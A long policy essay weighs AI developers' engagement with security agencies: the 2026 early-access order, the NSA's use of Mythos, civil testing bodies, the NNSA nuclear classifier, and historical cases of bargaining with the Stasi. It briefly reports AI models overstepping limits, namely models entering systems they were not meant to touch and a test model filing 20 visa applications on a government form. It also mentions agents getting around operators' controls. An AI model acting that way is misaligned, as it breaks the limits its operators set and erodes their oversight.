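# Should AI Developers Engage with State Security Agencies on Model Access and Safety?

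## What does it mean for an AI developer to engage with a security agency?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. These models can write software, find flaws in existing software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments both want them and worry about them, because a model that finds flaws can help defend a hospital's network or help someone break into it. In 2026, several models got into systems that their developers had not meant them to touch.

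State security agencies, the government bodies responsible for intelligence, internal security and defence, ask AI developers for early access to models, a role in overseeing how models are built and released, and reports when a model misbehaves. A developer engages with an agency when it agrees to any of these requests. People disagree about whether it should, since an agency that protects people from attack may also spy on people, or help to imprison or kill them. The answer depends largely on which agency is asking, what it would receive, and what would happen to the developer if it refused.

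### The agencies and the civil testing bodies

A signals intelligence agency intercepts calls, messages and other electronic signals, breaks the codes that protect them, and usually defends its own government's networks as well. The National Security Agency (NSA) does this in the United States, and GCHQ does it in Britain. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is useful for both spying and defence.

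Internal security agencies work inside their own country against spies and terrorists, and in repressive states against the government's opponents too. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does this alongside ordinary police work, so its officers can arrest the people they investigate. China's Ministry of State Security combines internal security with espionage abroad. Defence agencies prepare for and fight wars. The largest in the US is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. These types of agency overlap. The NSA, an intelligence agency, is part of the Defense Department. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, now also chairs the White House's task force on AI.

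A civil testing body is separate from the security services. Its staff measure what a model can do and how it fails, and they do not run informants, intercept messages or choose targets. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

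The civil body and the security agencies are less separate than the organisation chart suggests. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, that a group of national security experts from several agencies regularly gives feedback, and that the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre, since renamed CAISSI, has also stopped publishing its research, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A developer that gives a model to the civil body cannot assume that the security agencies will learn nothing from it.

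### Five forms of engagement

In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model before the developer makes it available to others. The agency can use the unreleased model for a limited time (up to 30 days under the voluntary scheme in the executive order of June 2026) and may also gain information about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, warns that developers who take part may face closer questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Testers who measure how well a model breaks into networks also learn something about how to use it for that purpose.

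Operational use is an agency's use of a model for its own missions. The developer supplies a working tool, normally for the length of a contract, and the agency pays for it. Unlike a test, which produces findings about the model, a mission produces findings about someone else or an action against them. In practice, testing and operational use can be hard to tell apart. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* relays New York Times reporting that the NSA has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model "on an experimental basis". Its staff were testing the defences of American military networks and checking how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The first use is defensive, while the second may have begun as a test of the model but yields the information an attacker would need.

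Developers and security agencies share intelligence about threats with each other. In December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies announced that several AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, reported that days earlier Anthropic had published theoretical work on attacking one family of encryption methods, after showing the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Such disclosures tell the agency about a weakness that defenders can repair, but that a signals intelligence agency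 could use to read other people's messages. In this case the NSA warned the public. Developers may also tell agencies what they know about users who attempt attacks, which involves sharing personal data.

Developers have reason to want threat intelligence from security agencies in return. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the leading American developers are at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the Rand Corporation, a research institute, which would leave them exposed to state-backed hackers. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. An agency that tracks those hackers can tell a developer who is targeting it and how, better than any private security firm can.

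An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that its model caused or nearly caused harm. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had sent 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department had processed none of them, and an official there said the model had compromised no systems. Such a report describes the developer's own failure, so it matters who reads it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, will build the government's reporting system. *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review) reports that the Justice Department has set up its own task force, with FBI members, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and to act as the department's contact with the White House group.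 A report that a developer sends for safety reasons may therefore easily reach a prosecutor.

Agency oversight of development is the most intrusive form of engagement, because the developer gives up information about its internal workings and some control over its own decisions. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord on the safety of advanced models, and Stan reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, will help run its working group. By December the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This oversight is indirect, since officials set the dates and private auditors do the inspecting.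 Control over who may use a model is much more forceful. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What "access" covers

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." As Defense One pointed out, "access" could cover several arrangements, and Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had provided an unreleased system. The arrangements differ in who can see what the model is doing, who can stop it, and which tasks it will carry out.

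The mildest form of engagement is use through the company's own service. The model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the agency's staff send it requests, much as any business customer would. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers through a service the government had cleared for official use. The developer can keep its filters running, cut off the agency's access and, where the contract allows, check for misuse.

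When a copy of the model is inside a government network, the agency's staff run it on machines that the developer's staff often cannot see into, especially if the network is classified. The developer then largely has to trust the agency to follow use restrictions, meaning contract terms or policies that forbid certain uses, because it has no practical way to notice a breach. The US government wants to use contracts to settle who controls the model. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directs the agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system they depend on, block its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. He has a serious reason, which is that soldiers cannot have a supplier switching off a system they rely on in combat. But switching a model off is also the strongest way a developer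 can enforce its restrictions.

Lastly, access can mean a test version with the safeguards removed. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them. Removing these safeguards for a test makes sense, because they hinder a tester who wants to know what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Leaving such a version on an agency's servers after the test would be far more dangerous than leaving the standard one, so a developer that agrees to "testing" still has to ask who keeps the copy and when they will delete it.

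### Chosen, pressed and compelled

A developer's share of responsibility for what an agency does depends partly on how free the developer was to refuse, because people blame others less for what they could not avoid. Anthropic seems to have freely chosen to show its encryption results to the government before publishing them, since nothing in the reporting suggests a demand. But governments can also legally compel developers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That order restricted access to a model rather than giving an agency access, but it shows that the government is willing to use its legal powers on developers.

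Most engagement in the United States falls between voluntary and compulsory, in that a developer may refuse but may face consequences for refusing. The June order rules out compulsory licensing of new models, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form with mandatory implications. Three days after signing the order, Trump signed the White House memorandum, which directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, for instance for testing or sharing threat intelligence, so even a government pressing for full engagement accepts that a company might continue some forms of it after losing others.

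Incident reporting is harder to classify. The White House task force called it a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement named no penalties for companies that fail to comply. Without penalties, the obligation probably counts as pressure. It and the other forms of engagement could still become law. The law firm Linklaters advises in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* that a president can easily revise or repeal the order's ban on compulsory clearance.

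Pressure does not excuse everything a developer does. A threat to its whole business is a much better excuse than the loss of one contract, which a rich company can bear. Earlier choices also matter, because a developer that volunteers to build a version of its model for classified networks, and is later forced to leave it there, helped create that situation.

### Who stands to gain and who to lose

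The people at risk, whom engagement is meant to protect, are easiest to identify in the encryption case. Anyone who banks online or sends private messages relies on encryption, and the NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. The people at risk also include users of a faulty model and bystanders whose systems it damages. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but safety and public trust will require collaboration with the government and others.

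The possible victims are people under surveillance, dissidents, and foreigners whom an agency spies on or attacks. Trump's White House memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires respect for the Constitution and for the privacy of American citizens. It does not rule out lawful surveillance, and this passage offers foreign targets no protection. The civil-liberties group EPIC dismisses the language on rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Kosiba answers that a person will always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. That may well be true, but the protection would still be only as good as the law and the person checking. Some people are also at risk from both sides, such as a dissident abroad who needs sound encryption against her own government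 and may also be a target of another government.

### Four answers

Developers, officials and legislators have taken up positions that come down to four, although the last two lack a clear champion among them.

- Engage fully: Trump asks for this in the White House memorandum, where he wants the most advanced models to reach national security staff without delay and no supplier to be able to block their use.
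- Engage with use restrictions: Anthropic does this, supplying Mythos to the NSA while, as Defense One reports, it remains in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on certain military uses.
- Deal only with civil testing bodies: Senator Adam Schiff comes nearest, with one of three bills that, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would give evaluation to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, though such a regulator would not by itself stop a developer from dealing with the NSA.
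- Refuse: a developer would give the agencies only what the law compels, an answer that none of the six companies CNA lists as meeting the task force in December (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) follows in practice, since all six already deal voluntarily with a body that the Director of National Intelligence chairs.

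## What access do security agencies have to AI models, and what has it yielded?

The voluntary scheme for early access rests on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order is under 1,200 words and leaves most of the practical detail to a framework that his officials wrote over the summer and kept secret. The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos by August and did not need the scheme to start.

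### What the order set up

Trump nearly signed a more demanding version in May. That draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before their public release. He called off the signing hours beforehand, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, saying that he disliked parts of the draft and that it might hurt American companies competing with China. Under the version he did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the scheme works like this:

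1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the head of CISA and others.
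3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order's ban on compulsory licensing covers all four steps.

Under the order, the government's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The public gets it after them, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' period may last. Press accounts, such as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, often treat the 30 days as a preview before public release. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had opposed the longer draft, called the cut from 90 days "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. That may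 be true of the government's period, but the partners' period is added to it.

Critics object most to the "covered model" label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The developer chooses whether to hand over a model, but the NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, using tests that the developer may never see.

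Trump attached no penalty to the label, so Koopman's point matters only if officials act on the label, which they could. In June the administration put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took both off the market, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A formal NSA finding that a model is a dangerous hacking tool would make export controls easier to justify next time. A developer that received the label and then refused to share the model would also have to explain itself to its customers. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a lawyers' briefing on Mondaq, adds that staying out risks national security scrutiny and harm to a company's reputation.

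Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that publishing the threshold would let a developer train a model to score just below it and would show hackers which abilities worry the NSA. They can add that developers may ask in advance whether a model still in development will be covered. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* judged that companies had gained a lot of influence over which models the scheme covers. It quoted Sacks saying that officials had agreed to apply the scheme only to models that mark a real jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos.

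But Sacks was describing conversations, and the order contains no such limit. It does include a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A developer who disputes the label, or whose model leaks while the government holds it, would have to sue under some other law. So Koopman is right that the label is involuntary and hard to contest. How much it harms a developer will depend on what officials do with it.

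### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The officials had until 1 August to write the framework, which was supposed to set the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for the government's 30 days of access to a model. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework. The official did not claim the framework was classified, saying only that the White House had no duty to broadcast everything unclassified.

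The decision quickly drew complaints. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" in a post that Forlini quoted. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), several groups warned the administration that unaccountable rules would erode public trust in it. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get the document. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains the nonprofit's objection that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers can have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. Allen wants rigorous testing but doubts that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies will do it in good faith.

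The government answered on 30 October and released nothing, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small site called Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's letter and its index of the documents. It reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed that releasing such material could cause "grave damage to national security", and it relied partly on an exemption for classified information. That seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later or the official was speaking loosely.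 A week after the government's answer, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims, and the framework was still secret.

The index lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. So at least the partner part of the scheme is operating, and it started five weeks before officials finished its rules. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. In the order, Trump asked officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get the new models, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them is a partner. There is a case for hiding the names, since a list of organisations repairing their systems would interest attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the seven pages of rules.

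The large developers have seen the framework and can decide whether to join, but its secrecy prevents everyone else from judging their decision. An employee or customer has to rely on the company's account of what Anthropic or OpenAI has agreed to give the NSA. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, but the published evidence can't settle whether it is one, because only the unpublished rules would show what happens to a developer who refuses.

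### What the NSA does with the models it has

In late August, Kosiba said the NSA wanted "all the models", but Defense One pointed out that his remarks did not establish that the early-access scheme was fully working or that companies had begun supplying models through it. The scheme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This matters little to the NSA, which can download them without permission, but it matters more to defenders such as hospitals, because criminals would get an open-weight model that could hack as well as Mythos on the same day they did.

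The NSA's use of Mythos is the best-documented case of a security agency working with a frontier model, although the evidence is a newspaper's account of what current and former officials said. The officials described an experiment on American defences and the networks of four rival states, but did not say that the NSA had used its findings to break in.

The same access serves both defense and offense because finding a flaw is the same task whoever owns the computer. Suppose the NSA asks a model to examine the software in a router the US Army uses. The model reads the code, finds a mistake in how the router handles incoming messages, and writes a short program that exploits it to prove the flaw is real. The Army can now repair its routers. If the Chinese navy uses the same router, the NSA also has a way into Chinese ships, without having pointed the model at anything Chinese. Telling the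 manufacturer would protect everyone who owns the router, including the Chinese navy, so the agency has a reason to keep some discoveries secret.

The NSA's structure makes the two uses harder to separate. Its cybersecurity directorate works on both intelligence collection and defence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The directorate's head, David Imbordino, told a conference in September that the agency was looking at how AI could help it sort through much more of what it collects, which includes intercepted foreign communications. He did not say which models it would use. A model that can summarise long office reports can also summarise intercepted messages for an analyst, without any hacking skill.

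Anthropic therefore cannot supply a version of Mythos that can be used only for defense. It can require the agency to use Mythos only on American networks, but it then has to find out whether the agency complies. Defense One reports that the NSA has obtained carve-outs from Anthropic despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which led the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. Defense One does not specify what the carve-outs allow.

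Many people would see nothing wrong with the NSA searching for weaknesses in Russian or North Korean military networks. Both governments run hacking operations, and an agency that can see into their networks may be able to warn the victims. A developer who agrees can supply the agency knowing that its model may be used this way. The experiment with Mythos is a problem for a developer who wants to help only with defence, because it suggests that an agency given a strong hacking model will try it on other people's networks within months.

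### What the agencies know that outside testers do not

The best argument for giving security agencies access is that they know things nobody else is allowed to know. Suppose a tester without a security clearance asks a model how to build part of a nuclear weapon and gets a confident, detailed answer. Neither the tester nor the developer can tell whether the design would work, because the correct answer is secret and anyone who knows it would commit a crime by telling them. The developer could train the model to refuse every question about nuclear physics, but it would then also refuse legitimate questions from students, doctors and power engineers.

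In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The two then built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones. The NNSA could not share its secret knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could lawfully share and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 per cent.

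This is a real result that a civil testing body could not have produced alone, but it is preliminary, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product. The classifier missed about one dangerous prompt in twenty. The prompts were also invented for the test, whereas a careful weapons builder would spread his questions over many innocent-looking conversations. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them. At that error rate, a popular chatbot would wrongly flag many harmless users, such as physics students.

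What each side gave up matters most to the question of engagement. The NNSA had to run the models to test them, but the classifier required only a list. The useful knowledge went from the agency to the developer, and the agency gained no new tool for its own missions.

The NSA can make a similar claim about hacking. Its staff know how foreign intelligence services break into networks and what stops them, and a benchmark built on that knowledge should predict real attacks better than one built from public puzzles. This is plausible, but the benchmark is classified, so there is no public evidence for it. The agencies are also fairly new to the work. A former federal official told CyberScoop that when the intelligence agencies looked at earlier models, there was "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected each model to do. The official thought the agencies were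 now ready to test models on their own, in which case most of the evidence for their special skill at testing does not exist yet.

### Patching, encryption and theft

The second argument is that every week in which only defenders have a model like Mythos is valuable, because it can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and attackers will sooner or later have a model as good. The strongest evidence for this is what Anthropic itself did before the order existed. Breaking Defense reports that the company delayed the release of Mythos and gave a preview version to about 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence so that they could repair the flaws first.

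An agency could improve on that because it can see which flaws attackers are already using, and so which to repair first, and because it can reach organisations that aren't customers of any AI company. In the order, Trump told the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would divide up the work of scanning software, confirm the flaws they found and distribute the repairs. The design is sensible, because without it several teams would find the same flaw while nobody checked a water company's software. Its results are hard to judge. Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which AI companies take part in the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, and the government's index lists no such document.

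The encryption warning of December 2026 is the clearest recent product of cooperation between developers and the NSA. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA reached their reassuring assessment together with the companies. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI.) They then urged banks, hospitals and others to upgrade faster, because they expect criminals and hostile states to get models with the same abilities. CNA reports that the White House's task force and the developers repeated the assessment when they met the next day.

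This helped the public by giving it both a warning and some reassurance, though it's less clear that only the NSA could have provided them. The outside cryptographers who saw Anthropic's own results can check mathematics well. The agencies could add knowledge of which important systems rely on the weakened methods, and the standing to make companies listen. However, they did not name the affected systems, so a bank reading the statement learns that it should hurry but not what to fix first.

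The third argument is protection against theft, and the public evidence for it is thin. The danger is real, since developers reportedly lack the security they would need against state-backed hackers. If China's intelligence services stole a model such as Mythos, they would get its hacking ability without the developer's filters. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, stresses this risk in a letter praising the NSA's expertise (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The closest thing to an example came in June, when the administration restricted Anthropic's two models and then, Forlini reports, worked with the company to strengthen their security before letting them back on the market. That help followed an order Anthropic could not refuse, and it may have concerned misuse by customers as much as theft.

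Access also raises the risk of theft, because each copy of a model on a government server is another copy that could be stolen. The order's drafters evidently saw this danger, since it calls for protections against leaks and disloyal insiders during the government's 30 days of access. An agency can warn a developer about hackers without holding its model, so a developer mainly worried about theft has reason to ask for warnings first.

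### The cost to civil testing

Civil testing bodies lost influence as the security agencies gained a formal role. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times). Officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI kept testing models internally, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

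The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, but it had not ended by November. By then the centre had lost two directors since the spring, one within days of his appointment, according to the Associated Press. Some critics quoted there fear that the White House could soften or bury the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it money and attention. The public no longer learns how particular models performed, but the centre can still publish advice to developers. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, for handling incidents in which AI agents (models that act on their own) get around their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

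Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into power stations would help attackers, but that can't justify stopping everything. Before the halt, CAISI had published evaluations describing serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Budd argues that these reports helped American researchers and businesses avoid unsafe products, and he asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible. OpenAI also talked to officials about preserving CAISI's role, so at least one large developer thought a civil testing body was worth defending.

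In early September the director of Britain's AISI, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Later that month Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official defended the request, saying that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.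 Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for testing twice in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The White House had a reason worth considering. If a model can find thousands of flaws in American systems, the government may want to repair them before any foreign government, even a friendly one, gets the model. But AISI tests models before release so that developers can fix problems in time. If it has to wait for the US government to finish its repairs, it may get the model too late to change anything.

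In October the administration lifted the restriction. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, though the news comes from a single newspaper, the Telegraph. If the report is right, British objections ended the restriction within weeks.

In both episodes the pressure came from the National Cyber Director's office, part of the White House, so neither shows the NSA pushing a civil testing body aside. A developer's refusal to deal with the NSA would not have kept CAISI publishing. Still, the order gave the Director's office its say over who sees new models, and the September request shows the office using its influence to decide which other testers a developer may work with. A developer that joins the scheme to improve safety could end up with fewer people checking its models.

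### Which tests need a security agency

Civil testing bodies have shown that they can measure what a model does and find its faults without a security agency in charge. CAISI tested DeepSeek models that anyone could download, and it used no secrets that would have kept the results from the public. AISI, also a civil body, tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models, before its release by agreement with the developer. Until June, CAISI could share its findings with other researchers, who could check and build on them. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that such sharing was unlikely to continue if the security agencies took more control.

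The nuclear work did need a body with secret knowledge. Warning developers about which foreign hackers are targeting them also needs such a body, as does testing a model against the army's own networks, which no sensible government would let a civil institute attack. In the nuclear case, the agency tested the models and then gave the developer information. It did not need to keep a model for its own missions, and a developer could offer an agency the same terms in other fields.

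Hacking ability falls in between, because civil testers and the NSA can each assess part of it. A civil tester can run a model against a simulated company network and count how often it gets in. The NSA can judge whether the same methods would work on a well-defended target, and whether foreign spies already use them. Senator Budd wants both kinds of test because they complement each other. Trump's order makes combining them harder than necessary. It requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they build the benchmark, but omits the department from the list of those the NSA's director must consult before labelling a model. The order also gives CAISI's testers no formal way to object if they think the NSA has misjudged a model.

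## What has dealing with repressive agencies to protect people achieved, and at what cost?

People bargained with security agencies to protect others long before AI models existed, and some of those agencies were far worse than any that now asks for early access. Historians and courts have had decades to examine what happened. The American early-access scheme is a few months old and most of its results are secret, so the older cases are probably better evidence of how such bargains turn out.

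### Stolpe and the Stasi

Manfred Stolpe, a lawyer by training, was a senior official of the Protestant church in East Germany from 1962 until 1989. Dissidents met in its parishes because the communist government allowed the church more freedom than most organisations. When the police arrested a dissident or a family applied to leave the country, Stolpe often pleaded their case with the state. That meant talking to the Ministry of State Security (the Stasi), which was both the secret police and the foreign intelligence service.

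Stolpe wanted leniency, such as a release or an exit permit. What he gave in return is still disputed. By 1992 he was the elected head of the state of Brandenburg, and a public argument began over Stasi files that listed him as an informer (an "unofficial collaborator") under the code name "Sekretär". According to The Berlin Spectator (2019), Stolpe always said that his contacts had helped church members, while his critics took the files as proof that he was an agent. No one can check how many people he helped, because a dissident whom the Stasi decided not to arrest would not have known who had helped them.

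The case against Stolpe rests largely on secrecy. A German radio essay, *Die Mauer in den Koepfen* (1996), argued that East Germans had agreed on a rule that anyone who met the Stasi secretly and told it internal matters about people behind their backs was an informer. The rule applies regardless of motive. It protects the people being discussed, who can't correct a mistake or decide that the risk to them is too great. But it makes a negotiator's work difficult. Stolpe could hardly ask the Stasi to free a man without saying something about him, if only that he was more frightened than dangerous, and an interrogator could use that. If Stolpe had announced each meeting beforehand, the Stasi would probably have stopped meeting him.

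Some people who knew the church's position sided with Stolpe. A Protestant church inquiry found that he had "remained a man of the church", judging by the title of its report in a library catalogue, IxTheo's *Stolpe, Manfred 1936-2019*. The church was not a neutral judge of its own negotiator. But DW's *Former DDR Minister Defends Stolpe in Stasi Claim* (2003) reported that Markus Meckel, a former East German foreign minister, also called him a "man of the church" and said there was no proof that he had worked for the Stasi.

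The courts couldn't settle it either. In 1996 a Berlin lawyer and politician said on television that Stolpe had served the Stasi for over 20 years, and Stolpe sued to stop him repeating it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 25 October 2005* (2005) describes two possible meanings of the remark. Stolpe might have agreed, openly or tacitly, to collect information for the Stasi, or he might have agreed to nothing but knowingly told it things it found useful. The lawyer could prove neither, and the Stasi's file on Stolpe no longer existed. The court ruled for Stolpe without finding him innocent. It did so on the fairly narrow ground that a speaker who can still make himself clear in future may not defend an ambiguous remark by relying on its milder meaning.

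The second meaning is more troubling for anybody in Stolpe's position. A person can fit it just by having a long series of conversations with people who write everything down, even without a contract or any wish to harm anyone.

### Buying prisoners

Between 1962 and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany, in cash or goods, to free nearly 34,000 political prisoners. Church officials and lawyers, including East Germany's Wolfgang Vogel, handled much of the bargaining, and both governments kept the trade secret for many years. A commonly quoted average is about 40,000 Deutsche Marks per prisoner, but from 1977 East Germany charged nearly 96,000, so the true average was probably higher. Including payments to let families reunite, West Germany spent more than 3 billion marks.

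This was an enormous gain for the prisoners, and West German officials could count them as they arrived. Many went west straight from their cells, without warning or a chance to say goodbye to their families. East Germany got hard currency it badly needed and got rid of opponents who might have caused trouble at home.

The trade also gave East Germany a financial reason to hold prisoners, since each one was worth 96,000 marks, though it is much harder to show that officials ever arrested anyone for the money. The payments may also have harmed the 16 million or so people who stayed in East Germany. If the 3 billion marks helped the government last longer, those people had to live under it for longer so that 34,000 others could leave, and nobody had asked them. I would not conclude from this that West Germany should have left the prisoners in prison, and few of its critics have wanted that.

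### Kasztner's train

Rezső Kasztner had far less room to bargain. A journalist, he had helped set up the Aid and Rescue Committee in Budapest, which smuggled Jews to safety from German-controlled countries. Germany occupied Hungary in March 1944. Starting in May, the SS, the Nazi force that ran the death camps, and the Hungarian police deported more than 400,000 Jews to Auschwitz in about eight weeks.

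Kasztner negotiated with Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer in charge of the deportations. Eichmann had offered to trade a million Jews for 10,000 trucks, which the Allies would not supply. Kasztner eventually got one train in return for a large ransom. It left Budapest on 30 June with about 1,700 people. The SS diverted it to the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp, but 1,670 of the passengers reached Switzerland in August and December. His defenders also credit him with saving most of the roughly 15,000 Jews whom the SS sent to forced labour in Austria instead of Auschwitz. His role in their survival is hard to judge because the SS had its own reasons to want the labour.

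By then Kasztner knew what happened at Auschwitz. In his home town of Kolozsvár, close to the Romanian border, people boarded the deportation trains believing the Germans would resettle them. Several hundred people from the town, including some of his relatives, had places on his own train. His accusers said he had kept the truth from everyone else to protect the deal.

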